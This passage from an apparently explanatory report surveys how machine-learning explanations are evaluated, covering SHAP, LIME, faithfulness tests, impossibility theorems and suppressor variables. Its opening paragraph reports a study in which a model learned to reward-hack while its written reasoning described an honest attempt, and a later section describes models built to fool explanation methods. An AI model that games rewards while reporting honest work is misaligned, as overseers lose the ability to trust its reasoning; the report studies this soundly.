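Pressure on the reasoning can also be indirect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers added a KL penalty, which keeps a model's outputs statistically close to those of an earlier version. The model learned to hack while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. A likely reason is that honest-sounding reasoning was closer to what the earlier version would have written, so the penalty favoured it even though nobody was trying to train the explanation.

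## Faithfulness and how explanations are tested

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. Written reasoning that leaves out a model's reward hacking is unfaithful, even if it sounds honest. Plausibility, by contrast, is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. Stability is how little an explanation changes between runs or nearly identical cases, and usefulness is whether it helps people do a task better.

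For the lending model, an explanation that always gave low income as the reason would be plausible and perfectly stable. But it would be wrong for a rejected applicant with an average income of 3 and Z = 0, whose score is below average only because of the neighbourhood. A complete list of a neural network's weights is faithful but nearly useless as an explanation.

A plausible explanation is easy to mistake for a faithful one. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which explanation methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. According to *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), a 2023 review of about 300 papers proposing new methods found that one in three evaluated them anecdotally.

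### Surrogate fit

The simplest test asks how well a surrogate g imitates the model f:

fidelity = (1/N) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), g(xᵢ))

L measures agreement between the surrogate and the model, for instance 1 if both give the same decision and 0 otherwise. The test assumes that a surrogate with the same outputs as the model reaches them for the same reasons. But if race and neighbourhood coincided exactly, a surrogate based on race would perfectly fit a lender's formula based on addresses.

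SHAP values pass this test automatically because they add up to the prediction. A false explanation that assigned the rejected applicant's entire −1.5 to income would also pass. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) compared how well explanations predicted a model's output with how well they matched its known reasoning. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across seven combinations of dataset and model, so a good fit to the output is unreliable evidence of faithfulness.

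### Deleting and inserting features

In a deletion test, the analyst changes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. A large change supports the explanation. A companion test changes the lowest-ranked features, which should have little effect on the output. In an insertion test, the analyst starts from an average or blank case and adds the real values in order of importance. For the rejected applicant, adding the neighbourhood lowers the score from 4 to 3, and then adding income lowers it to 2.5.

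The result depends on what replaces a deleted value. Replacing the applicant's values with averages moves the score by 1 for neighbourhood and 0.5 for income. If the analyst instead draws replacements from other applicants, and incomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the score moves by an average of 1 for neighbourhood and 0.9 for income. With a standard deviation of 2, income would move the score by an average of 1.6 and rank above neighbourhood. Rawal and colleagues point out that a suitable choice of replacement can give SHAP or LIME a perfect mark by definition. Like permutation importance and leave-one-out, deletion also creates combinations of values that never occur and can miss features that duplicate each other.

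A variant called remove-and-retrain avoids the strange combinations by training a new model without the top features and measuring how much accuracy is lost. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) notes that people who explain a model often lack the access this requires. The new model can also compensate for a missing feature by using a related one. If the true outcome equals the lending score, retraining without neighbourhood gives a mean squared error of 1, but only 0.64 if group membership is available as a substitute. So the result, like conditional importance, does not show how much the original model relied on the feature.

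### Tests with known answers

If the model is readable, the analyst can work out the right explanation and compare it with the one being tested. Some researchers have used a linear model's coefficients as the right explanation, but Carmichael and Scheirer consider this inappropriate for LIME and SHAP. In the lending model, for example, the coefficient of income is 1 for everybody, but income contributes −0.5 for the rejected applicant and 0 for someone with average income.

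Carmichael and Scheirer used models that are sums of separate terms, so each term's value is its true contribution. When a term combined two features, they compared its value with the total contribution the explanation gave to both. They tested five explanation methods on 2,000 random formulas and on models trained on four real datasets. An error of 0 means that the contributions are in exactly the right proportions. On the real data, SHAP's average error was at most 0.003 for tables and 0.049 for images of digits, while LIME's error ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. On the random formulas, all the methods generally did worse as the number of features and interactions grew.

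SHAP leads partly because of which explanation is counted as correct. When each term in a model contains one feature, the term minus its average is exactly that feature's marginal SHAP value. On a model of Boston house prices, a conditional version of SHAP had an error of 0.111, compared with 0.001 for ordinary SHAP, but conditional values are supposed to differ from marginal ones when features are correlated.

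Researchers can also generate data from a known formula, train a model on them, and check whether the features in the explanation match those in the formula. This test assumes that the model learned the formula. The random forest of Loftus and colleagues got the sign of parental income's effect wrong, so a faithful explanation of it would fail the test. Even when a model works well, a faithful explanation can look wrong because the model uses a suppressor variable, which improves predictions although it is unrelated to the target.

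Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, used synthetic data to look for "explanatory inversion", in which an explanation depends mainly on the model's output instead of on how the inputs lead to it. Their score is

IS = √[(R² + (1 − F)²) / 2]

R is the correlation between changes in the attributions and changes in the output when the analyst alters features. F is the average change in output from altering each feature, weighted by its attribution. The score is meant to run from 0 for an ideal explanation to 1 for pure inversion. Tan and colleagues then changed the test data so that an irrelevant feature varied with the outcome, which it had not done in training. The score for SHAP rose from 24.0% to 38.2% on a random forest and from 46.4% to 62.8% on an image classifier. The score for LIME on a text classifier rose only from 58.0% to 58.5%.

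They conclude from the non-zero scores that inversion exists in every setting they tested. But even a correct explanation can get a bad score. For the rejected lending applicant's exact SHAP values, replacing each input with its average gives F = −0.83, because both contributions are negative and the formula keeps their signs. F also changes with the units of the output. The increases are better evidence, provided the model ignores the irrelevant feature. An image classifier that never saw a bright corner pixel during training, for example, might still respond to one.

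Tan and colleagues also propose a correction, which shrinks attributions that vary a lot under small changes that don't alter the prediction. It lowered the score on the ordinary test data in all 15 combinations of model and method, but it reduced the increase caused by the irrelevant feature by only 1.8 percentage points on average, and it made the increase larger in four of the 15.

### Telling equally accurate models apart

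Models that make similar predictions, possibly for different reasons, form what researchers call a Rashomon set. Rawal and colleagues argue that a good test should favour different explanations when such models use different features. It should favour the same explanation when the models differ only on inputs that never occur. Their test, AXE, needs neither known answers nor altered rows:

1. Take the n features that the explanation ranks highest for a case.
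2. Find the k cases in the data that are closest to it on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the case from its outputs for those neighbours.
4. Repeat for every case, and report how often the prediction is right.

Rawal and colleagues tried AXE on models designed to deceive. These models decided by race or sex on realistic cases, but by a harmless feature on the artificial rows that LIME or SHAP creates. The researchers wrote true and false explanations by hand and compared how each test ranked them. AXE ranked the true explanation above the false one in all ten settings. The deletion test failed to do so in three, and its companion for unimportant features failed in seven. For one credit model, AXE gave 1.00 to the explanation that named sex and 0.68 to the one that named the harmless feature, while the deletion test gave them 0.032 and 0.148.

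These models based their real decisions on a single feature, so the feature they used was also the best predictor of their output. That isn't true in general. If incomes in the lending example are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one feature alone recovers the following share of decisions in a large dataset:

| Feature named as most important | Used by the formula | Decisions recovered |
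|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood | yes | 84% |
| Group membership | no | 70% |
| Income | yes | 66% |

AXE would score an explanation that lists group membership higher than one that lists income, even though the formula uses only income and neighbourhood. Rawal and colleagues' claim that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes is therefore too strong. AXE is good at detecting models that behave differently on artificial inputs, but it has the same weakness as conditional SHAP values when a proxy is present.

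### When methods disagree

Many analysts run several explanation methods and compare the results. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often run into disagreement between them. They mostly compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one said that the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable.

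Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four apply to the top k features of two explanations: the share they have in common, and the shares that also have the same rank, the same sign, or both. The other two apply to any chosen set of features, and are the rank correlation and the share of pairs in the same order. They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients:

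- On criminal-justice data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants.
- On news texts, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.
- On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over patches, but two of the gradient methods had a correlation of only 0.001 over single pixels.

Some of these disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. The plain gradient and a smoothed version of it measure slopes, while two other gradient methods measure contributions. The methods within each pair agreed with each other, but the two pairs consistently disagreed. In the lending model, for an applicant with an income of 1 and Z = 0, neighbourhood has the steeper slope (2 against 1) but income has the larger contribution (−2 against −1), so the two kinds of method rank the features differently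 and both are correct.

Agreement between explanations is not strong evidence either. Two random selections of five features out of seven have 71% of their features in common on average. The rejected applicant's marginal and conditional SHAP values rank neighbourhood, income and group in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1, even though only the conditional values are nonzero for group membership.

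In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to about 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. They chose Kernel SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it, which may reflect its popularity more than its faithfulness.

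### Differences between groups

An explanation method can be faithful on average and still poor for some people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how closely surrogate explanations matched the model, separately by sex or race, in four datasets on income, law students, intensive care and reoffending. For a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, LIME reproduced the decisions for the worst-served racial group 21.4 percentage points less often than average. In the income data, the gap between men and women was 20.6 points. When the model was a logistic regression, no gap exceeded 2.4 points. SHAP automatically matches the model when it uses all the features, so gaps appeared only when it used fewer.

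Balagopalan and colleagues also prove how such errors distort what an explanation shows about fairness. Let the residual be the surrogate's output minus the model's. The surrogate's difference in average output between the groups, minus the model's difference, equals the difference between the groups' average residuals. The surrogate I + 1 for the lending model gives both groups an average score of 4, so the model's difference of 1.2 does not appear in it. The average residuals are −0.6 in group 0 and +0.6 in group 1, and they differ by the same 1.2.

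If incomes are normally distributed as before, this surrogate also reproduces 66% of decisions in each group. Equal accuracy therefore does not guarantee that the explanation preserves the gap. An explanation can also nearly preserve the gap when accuracy is unequal. In the income data, accuracy differed by 20.6 points between the groups, but average residuals differed by only 0.8 points. An auditor who wants to compare average outcomes should look at the residuals.

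To find the causes, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, simulated 20,000 people and varied one property of the data at a time. They explained each model with LIME. The largest gaps all occurred with neural networks:

| Property of the data | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|
| A feature affects the outcome differently in each group | 27.63 points |
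| The training data omit part of one group's range | 4.52 points |
| One group is small in the training data | 1.6 points |
| A relevant feature is missing | 1.6 points |

LIME fits straight lines, so it probably has trouble when a network learns a different relationship for each group. Collecting more data on the smaller group would not solve this problem. In the simulations with a small group or a missing range, group membership had no direct effect on the outcome, and including it as a model input made the gaps larger.

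Balagopalan and colleagues tried several remedies. Giving extra weight to the samples that LIME's local model misclassified reduced the gaps for neural networks in three of the four datasets, though gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. Making the law-school model itself fairer reduced the accuracy gap of a decision-tree surrogate from 7.4 to 0.8 points. But the fairer model predicted that more than 99% of students would pass, so its predictions were easy to imitate for any group.

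A gap in how reliable explanations are for different groups may not hold from one hospital to another. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined a system that rates surgeons' skills and compared surgeons who operated on prostate glands of different sizes. At the first hospital, the reliability of the system's explanations was 0.54 for one group and 0.47 for the other. At the second, it was 0.63 for both. At the third, it was 0.58 and 0.63, so the first group had the less reliable explanations.

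### Experiments on people

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help the people who use it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Everyone assigned a model saw the same predictions, but the model had either two or eight features, and only some participants saw its coefficients.

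People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who saw the coefficients corrected this mistake less than the others. In a later experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out the unusual apartments, which suggests that the extra information had distracted people. The result can't be due to unfaithful explanations, because the coefficients were the model itself. However, the participants were online workers, not professionals.

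Doctors can also miss mistakes that an explanation makes visible. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians in 13 US states AI predictions with or without explanations (AHRQ PSNet, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, 2024). Each clinician judged the causes of acute respiratory failure in nine written cases, two of them without AI as a baseline (McKnight's Senior Living). Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with a standard model and explanations, but fell by 11.3 points with a deliberately biased model, and explanations did not prevent the harm (Patient Safety Learning, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, 2023). The explanations highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

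Newer results are mixed. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it examined, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with explanations added. The last increase was not statistically significant. But in a 2024 study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, radiologists' accuracy in finding lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher with saliency maps than with predictions alone, and they were more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong.

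A study has to include wrong predictions to show whether explanations help people judge when to trust a model. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so an explanation that merely made people more trusting would have appeared to improve their judgment. Deliberately faulty explanations are another useful control. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the contributions among the features in ten cases without telling the doctors. If people do equally well with shuffled explanations, the content of the real ones is not helping them.

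### Should readable models replace black boxes?

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of black boxes with explanations. The argument has three steps:

1. A completely faithful explanation "would equal the original model", so nobody would need the original.
2. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about the model in some cases.
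3. Explanations that are sometimes wrong are not good enough for high-stakes decisions, so these should use models that people can read directly.

The second step holds for a surrogate meant to replace the whole model, but not for every explanation. "With an income of 4, you would have got the loan" is much simpler than most credit models, and one query can show that it is exactly true. Such an explanation can still mislead by leaving things out, even though it is true.

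The conclusion also requires readable models to be accurate enough. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, report a comparison between the explainable boosting machine, which adds up curves for single features and some pairs, and XGBoost, a widely used method for boosted trees. The scores below give the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one:

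| Dataset | Readable model | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Heart disease | 0.898 | 0.851 |
| Card fraud | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The figures come from the documentation of the software that provides the readable model, and cover only three tables of data. But they support Rudin's view that opaque models are often no more accurate than readable ones. The fraud data also show a limit to readability, because the features are anonymised and a reader can learn very little from a curve for an unnamed feature.

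For language models, there may be no readable alternative. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, shares Rudin's objections to post-hoc explanation but notes that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. Leonelli proposes that the language model should only extract facts from text, while a network of probabilities specified by experts does the reasoning, which people could then inspect and challenge. The extraction step would remain opaque, and Leonelli calls the translation between text and the network's variables an unsolved problem.

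Hatherley and colleagues reject the third step, at least for medicine. They argue that an explanation can be valuable without reproducing a model's reasoning, just as doctors rely on colleagues whose explanations may not match how they reached a judgment. A simplified account can help a doctor predict how the output would change with different inputs, and a 2021 experiment found that explanations improved this ability. Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations can encourage overconfidence, and suggest requiring doctors to record their own judgment before they see the AI's. The apartment study gives this some support: participants who saw the coefficients were better at correcting the model's mistakes when they had made their own estimates first.

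The comparison with human colleagues is less convincing. A doctor can question a colleague and learn over time when to trust them, whereas a surrogate's errors may be concentrated in one group of patients without anyone noticing. The lung study shows that explanations can help, but Jabbour and colleagues found that doctors can't be relied on to notice a biased model even when the explanation reveals the problem.

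That last difficulty affects readable models as well. In the first two apartment experiments, participants made the largest errors with the eight-feature model with visible coefficients, both in guessing its predictions and in estimating prices. Replacing a black box with a readable model removes the errors a surrogate would introduce, but people can still make mistakes when they use the model. A readable model is still worth trying first for a lender with a modest table of features, since it may be as accurate as a black box and an auditor can check it directly. Either way, the lender should test its loan officers on cases that the model gets wrong.

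## What cannot be inferred from attribution scores

An attribution score alone does not show how a model's output responds to a change in a feature. The rejected applicant's income is 0.5 below average and has a marginal SHAP value of −0.5. Because the lending formula is linear, a loan officer can divide −0.5 by −0.5 to get the true slope, +1. In a curved model, the score could rise, fall or stay flat near the applicant's income and still give the same attribution.

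*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the possible models are varied enough, SHAP and similar methods can be no better than guessing how a model behaves near a given case.

### The theorem

The result has four premises:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the prediction minus the average prediction over the background data.
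- Linearity: when a model is a sum of one-feature terms, each feature's attribution comes from its own term.
- A wide baseline: some of the background data lie outside the neighbourhood of the case that the question is about.
- A rich class of models: for any model in the class, there are others that behave identically in that neighbourhood and differently elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this.

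Marginal SHAP satisfies the first two. So does Integrated Gradients, a method for differentiable models that averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline case x′ to the case x:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

With a single baseline case, f(x′) takes the place of the average prediction. Analysts can also average the result over many baseline cases.

Now take a yes-or-no question about the model near x, such as whether the score rises with income there. A test answers it from the attributions alone, and may use chance. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of a "yes" among all models for which "yes" is correct. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a "no" among all models for which "no" is correct. The theorem is that

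sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Someone who never looks at the model and answers "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which already add up to 1.

The proof constructs two models that the test cannot tell apart:

1. Take one model whose score rises near the case and another whose score falls there.
2. Change the first model's values outside the neighbourhood, where some of the background data lie. This changes its average prediction but not its behaviour near the case.
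3. By completeness, the attributions have to absorb the change in the average. Linearity allows the change to go to one chosen feature, so its attribution can take any value.
4. Do the same to the second model until its attributions equal the first model's.

Because the test receives the same numbers for both models, it returns "yes" with the same probability q for each. Its sensitivity is therefore at most q and its specificity at most 1 − q.

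### A curved example

The conflict arises even in a quadratic with one feature, of a kind that Bilodeau and colleagues also analyse. Let f(x) = ax² − x, and suppose the background data have mean 0 and mean square 0.6. At x = 1, the prediction is a − 1, while the average prediction is 0.6a. Because there is only one feature, every complete method gives it an attribution of 0.4a − 1. The slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1.

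At x = 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for every a between 0.5 and 2.5. When a = 1, for example, the attribution is −0.6 and the slope is +1. If the model were linear, a positive attribution here would mean that the score rises with x, because x = 1 is above the average.

Anyone who knows that the model has this exact form can still recover the slope, because it equals 5 times the attribution plus 4. This stops working as soon as the second coefficient is also unknown. For f(x) = ax² + bx, the attribution is 0.4a + b and the slope is 2a + b, and some choice of a and b produces any pair of values:

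| Model | Prediction at x = 1 | Average prediction | Attribution | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5x² + 7x | 2 | −3 | 5 | −3 |
| −1.25x² + 5.5x | 4.25 | −0.75 | 5 | +3 |

Even for a model class as simple as quadratics with unrestricted coefficients, the attribution is useless for finding the direction of the slope.

### Is this only a worst case?

Sensitivity and specificity are defined here by the least favourable model, but an auditor may care more about typical models. In the first example, if a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the attribution has the same sign as the slope in about 70% of draws. Always answering "falling" would be right almost as often, because the slope is negative in 69% of draws. The sign of the attribution correctly identifies only 2% of the rising cases.

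These percentages depend on an invented distribution of models. To find out what ordinary training produces, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on tables and images and applied the attributions to two tasks. The recourse task is to determine whether raising or lowering a feature improves the output. The spurious-feature task is to determine whether the output depends on a feature at all near the case. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often close to random guessing. The experiments also included three methods that the theorem doesn't cover: plain gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the case.

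These experiments are good evidence that the troublesome models exist in practice, although they cannot establish how common such models are in general.

### Models simple enough to explain

Another objection is that training may favour smooth models, for which attributions and slopes agree. In the quadratic family, the slope minus the attribution is 1.6a. If a is known to be between −1 and 1, the slope must be between 3.4 and 6.6 when the attribution is 5.

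Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove a more general version. For a smooth model, an attribution that is complete and linear, and gives zero to unused features, equals the slope times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that is zero for linear models. If the attribution also changes only moderately when the model does, the model's maximum curvature bounds the remainder. This bound also grows with the number of features, so it may be too loose to be useful for a model with hundreds of them.

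Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend the question to other kinds of explanation. They start with the models a user considers possible and remove those that disagree with the prediction for the case. They then check what the explanation rules out in addition. An explanation is informative if, on a random sample of other cases, it has some chance of excluding a pattern of predictions that was still possible before. This is a low bar, and several methods fail to clear it:

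| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions | functions with limited slope and curvature |
| Marginal SHAP | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | trees of any depth |
| Some counterfactual | trees of any depth, continuous functions | trees of limited depth |
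| Closest counterfactual | | trees of any depth, continuous functions |

An anchor is a rule, such as "income below 3 and Z = 0", together with the share of cases it covers that get the same decision as the case being explained. If the rule has no exceptions, we can infer the decision for every case it covers, but if even 1% of those cases are exceptions, they could be anywhere in the region the rule covers.

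A rejected applicant who is given the counterfactual "With an income of 4.5, you would have got the loan" learns the decision only at that income. An irregular enough model could still refuse the same applicant at 4.6. If the lender guarantees that 4.5 is the closest income that would have been approved, the applicant also learns that every smaller change fails, but search software usually gives no such guarantee. The lender could also state a limit on how fast the score changes. If 4.5 gets a score 0.5 above the threshold, and the score never changes by more than 2 per unit of income, then every income from 4.25 to 4.75 is enough.

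Even for additive models, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly, its scores can fail to show how the model behaves at other inputs. If a tree of unlimited depth determines income's contribution, knowing that contribution at an income of 2.5 reveals nothing about it at 2.6. Günther and colleagues prove that for such rich model classes, any finite number of explanations remains uninformative.

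Günther and colleagues' definition counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. A user who thinks highly irregular models are unlikely could still treat a SHAP value as evidence, though not proof. They leave a probabilistic definition to future work and accept that explanations are useful for debugging and exploring data. The practical conclusion is limited to high-stakes decisions, where the person receiving the explanation also needs to know how complex the model can be. Even a limit on tree depth may not help much if it is high, because a tree of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves, but one of depth 20 can have more than a million.

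Simplicity also doesn't determine how to rank features that duplicate each other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are collinear, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders all the features, not that the scores add up. If group and neighbourhood coincided exactly, the models I + 2Z and I + 2(1 − A) would be equally accurate. A faithful ranking would put neighbourhood above group for one model and group above neighbourhood for the other, so it would change with the choice of model. Ranking the two features as tied would make the ranking stable but incomplete.

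### Scores of zero

Many analysts average the absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard the features with the lowest averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero in every real case even though the model depends on it.

A small grid is enough to see how. Suppose that two features each take values from 1 to 4, and that the four combinations in the middle never occur. The other twelve are equally common, and the model's outputs are:

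| | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 2 | x₁ = 3 | x₁ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| x₂ = 2 | 0 | −5 (never occurs) | 5 (never occurs) | 0 |
| x₂ = 3 | 0 | −5 (never occurs) | 5 (never occurs) | 0 |
| x₂ = 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the cases that occur, the output depends only on x₁. Consider x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, where the output is 1 and the average output is 0. If x₁ is added first, marginal filling includes the impossible combinations, and the expected output is (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−5) = −1. So x₁ contributes −1 when it is added first and +1 when it is added second, and its SHAP value, the average of the two, is 0. The same cancellation happens in every real case, so the entire attribution goes to x₂. An analyst who dropped x₁ because of its zero score would discard the only feature that affects the output in real cases.

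As a remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling every column independently before computing the SHAP values and averaging them. The cases to be explained then include the impossible combinations. In the grid, these make up a ninth of the shuffled cases, and x₁ has a SHAP value of 3 or −3 in each of them, so its average absolute SHAP value rises from 0 to 1/3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that after shuffling, a small average justifies discarding a feature, even for Kernel SHAP's approximate values. A large average is less conclusive, because the feature may matter only in combinations that never occur.

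Integrated Gradients can similarly give a score of zero to a feature that the model uses. *Null importance* (2026) proves that a feature with no effect on the function gets a score of zero, but the converse is false. For f(x) = x² − x, with baseline 0 and case 1, the slope rises from −1 to +1 along the path and averages zero, so x gets a score of zero even though it is the model's only input.

### Asking the model directly

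Shapley values divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, and the proof does not contradict that interpretation. Defenders of attribution can therefore reply that it was never meant to answer these questions, which is a fair defence of the mathematics but not of using the scores for recourse or for finding spurious features. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to statistics such as the mean, which are useful because people know which questions they can be used to answer. The results of attribution methods differ too much for the methods to be measuring a single kind of "importance". *φ-Table* (2025) separates two of the meanings by reporting the direction of a feature's effect apart from its size, since a feature with a U-shaped effect can matter a great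 deal without having an overall direction.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model about it. Suppose the question is whether any permitted change would get an applicant approved. The analyst tries n random permitted changes and answers "yes" if one succeeds. A "yes" is never wrong, so specificity is 100%. If a fraction ρ of the permitted changes would succeed, the chance of finding at least one is

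1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ

With ρ = 1%, 230 queries give a 90% chance of success. The number of queries needed grows quickly when many features must fall within particular ranges at the same time. If each of ten features must fall within a particular 40% of its range, ρ is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%, and a 90% chance takes about 22,000 queries. That is still fewer than the 100,000 queries in the earlier Kernel SHAP example.

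Direct querying also needs an assumption, that ρ is bounded away from zero. If ρ could be arbitrarily small, the worst-case sensitivity would be zero, and sensitivity and specificity would again sum to 1. But this assumption concerns only the changes the user cares about, and more queries make the answer more reliable, whereas more computation makes a SHAP value more precise but no more relevant to the question.

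*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) applies this approach to recourse. It scores each feature by the probability that changing it alone will produce the desired decision. Suppose the rejected applicant cannot move but could raise their income to 3, 3.5, 4 or 4.5, all equally likely. Two of the four values lead to approval, so income scores 50%, while neighbourhood scores 0. Marginal SHAP values rank the two features the other way round. Some applicants cannot reverse the decision through any change available to them, and any list of important features would wrongly suggest that they could.

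## Three kinds of dependence on data

"The model depends on income" can mean that income is in the formula, that income is associated with repayment, or that an explanation computed with certain background data gave income a large score. Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose, as before, that 90% of group 0 and 70% of group 1 repay, whatever their income and neighbourhood. Suppose also that the lender's software records each applicant's spending, which always equals income in the lender's data but is not used in the formula I + 2Z.

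| Feature | Overwriting it changes the score | Associated with repayment | Background data can change its SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | yes | no | yes |
| Neighbourhood | yes | yes | yes |
| Group | no | yes | only with conditional filling |
| Spending | no | no | only with conditional filling |

Conditional filling would give spending half of the rejected applicant's −0.5 for income, as it would with any exact duplicate of an input. If spending and income were unrelated in the background data, spending would get zero, but the slope of the score in income is +1 whatever the background data.

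### Suppressor variables

Even the best possible model can rely on a feature that is unrelated to the target. The use of income in the lending formula, although income does not predict repayment, therefore does not by itself show that the model was badly trained. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model needs a patient's age to detect an unusual reading, which makes age a suppressor variable.

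Their simplest example is

X₁ = Y − X₂

where X₂ is independent of the target Y. The best model is f = X₁ + X₂, which equals Y exactly. To put numbers on it, let Y and X₂ be normally distributed with mean 0 and variances of 1 and 9. X₁ alone then explains 10% of the variance in Y, X₂ alone explains none, and together they explain all of it. For a case with Y = 1 and X₂ = 3, X₁ is −2, and the usual methods give these results:

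| Method | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME coefficient, slope of partial dependence | 1 | 1 |
| Permutation importance (squared error) | 20 | 18 |
| Marginal SHAP | −2 | 3 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Smallest change that brings the prediction to 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Slope of the M plot | 0.1 | 0 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

Both versions of SHAP give the larger share to the feature that says nothing about Y.

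Haufe and colleagues define the statistical association property to rule this out. A method has the property if a non-zero importance for feature Xⱼ always indicates that Xⱼ is associated with the target:

Xⱼ gets importance ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are not independent

The property works in one direction only, so a method that gave every feature a score of zero would satisfy it. Haufe and colleagues regard it as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. The methods they list as lacking it include gradients, LIME, both versions of SHAP, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance, partial dependence, counterfactual explanations and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score through a neural network from the output back to the inputs. They also list pixel flipping, a deletion test for images. Many of these results come from formulas that Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023)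 derived for a similar problem with two features in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*.

Readable models have the same problem. The weights in X₁ + X₂ are plainly 1 and 1, but they don't show that one feature is there only to cancel noise in the other. How often this matters in practice is unknown. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says the frequency is hard to estimate and likely to vary between fields, and recommends simulations with realistic data for each application.

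### Does the model use a suppressor?

Overwriting X₂ with a value one unit higher raises the output by 1, so in that sense the model uses X₂. But if X₂ rose by 1 in the world, X₁ would fall by 1 and the output would stay the same. The output is also independent of X₂, so nobody could learn anything about X₂ from it. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such examples call into question what it means for a model to base its decision on a feature.

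A non-zero score for X₂ correctly describes the formula, but it does not imply that X₂ is informative about Y. A doctor who sees that age is important to a model might reject a good model, or wrongly conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease. Similarly, a hiring model may give weight to sex only to remove an irrelevant difference between men and women from a test score.

Haufe and colleagues argue that diagnosing models, making scientific discoveries and choosing interventions all require the statistical association property. That seems right for discovery, but too strong for some kinds of model diagnosis. An engineer checking whether the software can run without X₂ needs a method that gives X₂ a non-zero score, because a linear model would explain only 10% of the variance without it, so no single score for X₂ can serve both the engineer and the doctor.

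### Attempts to remove suppressors from explanations

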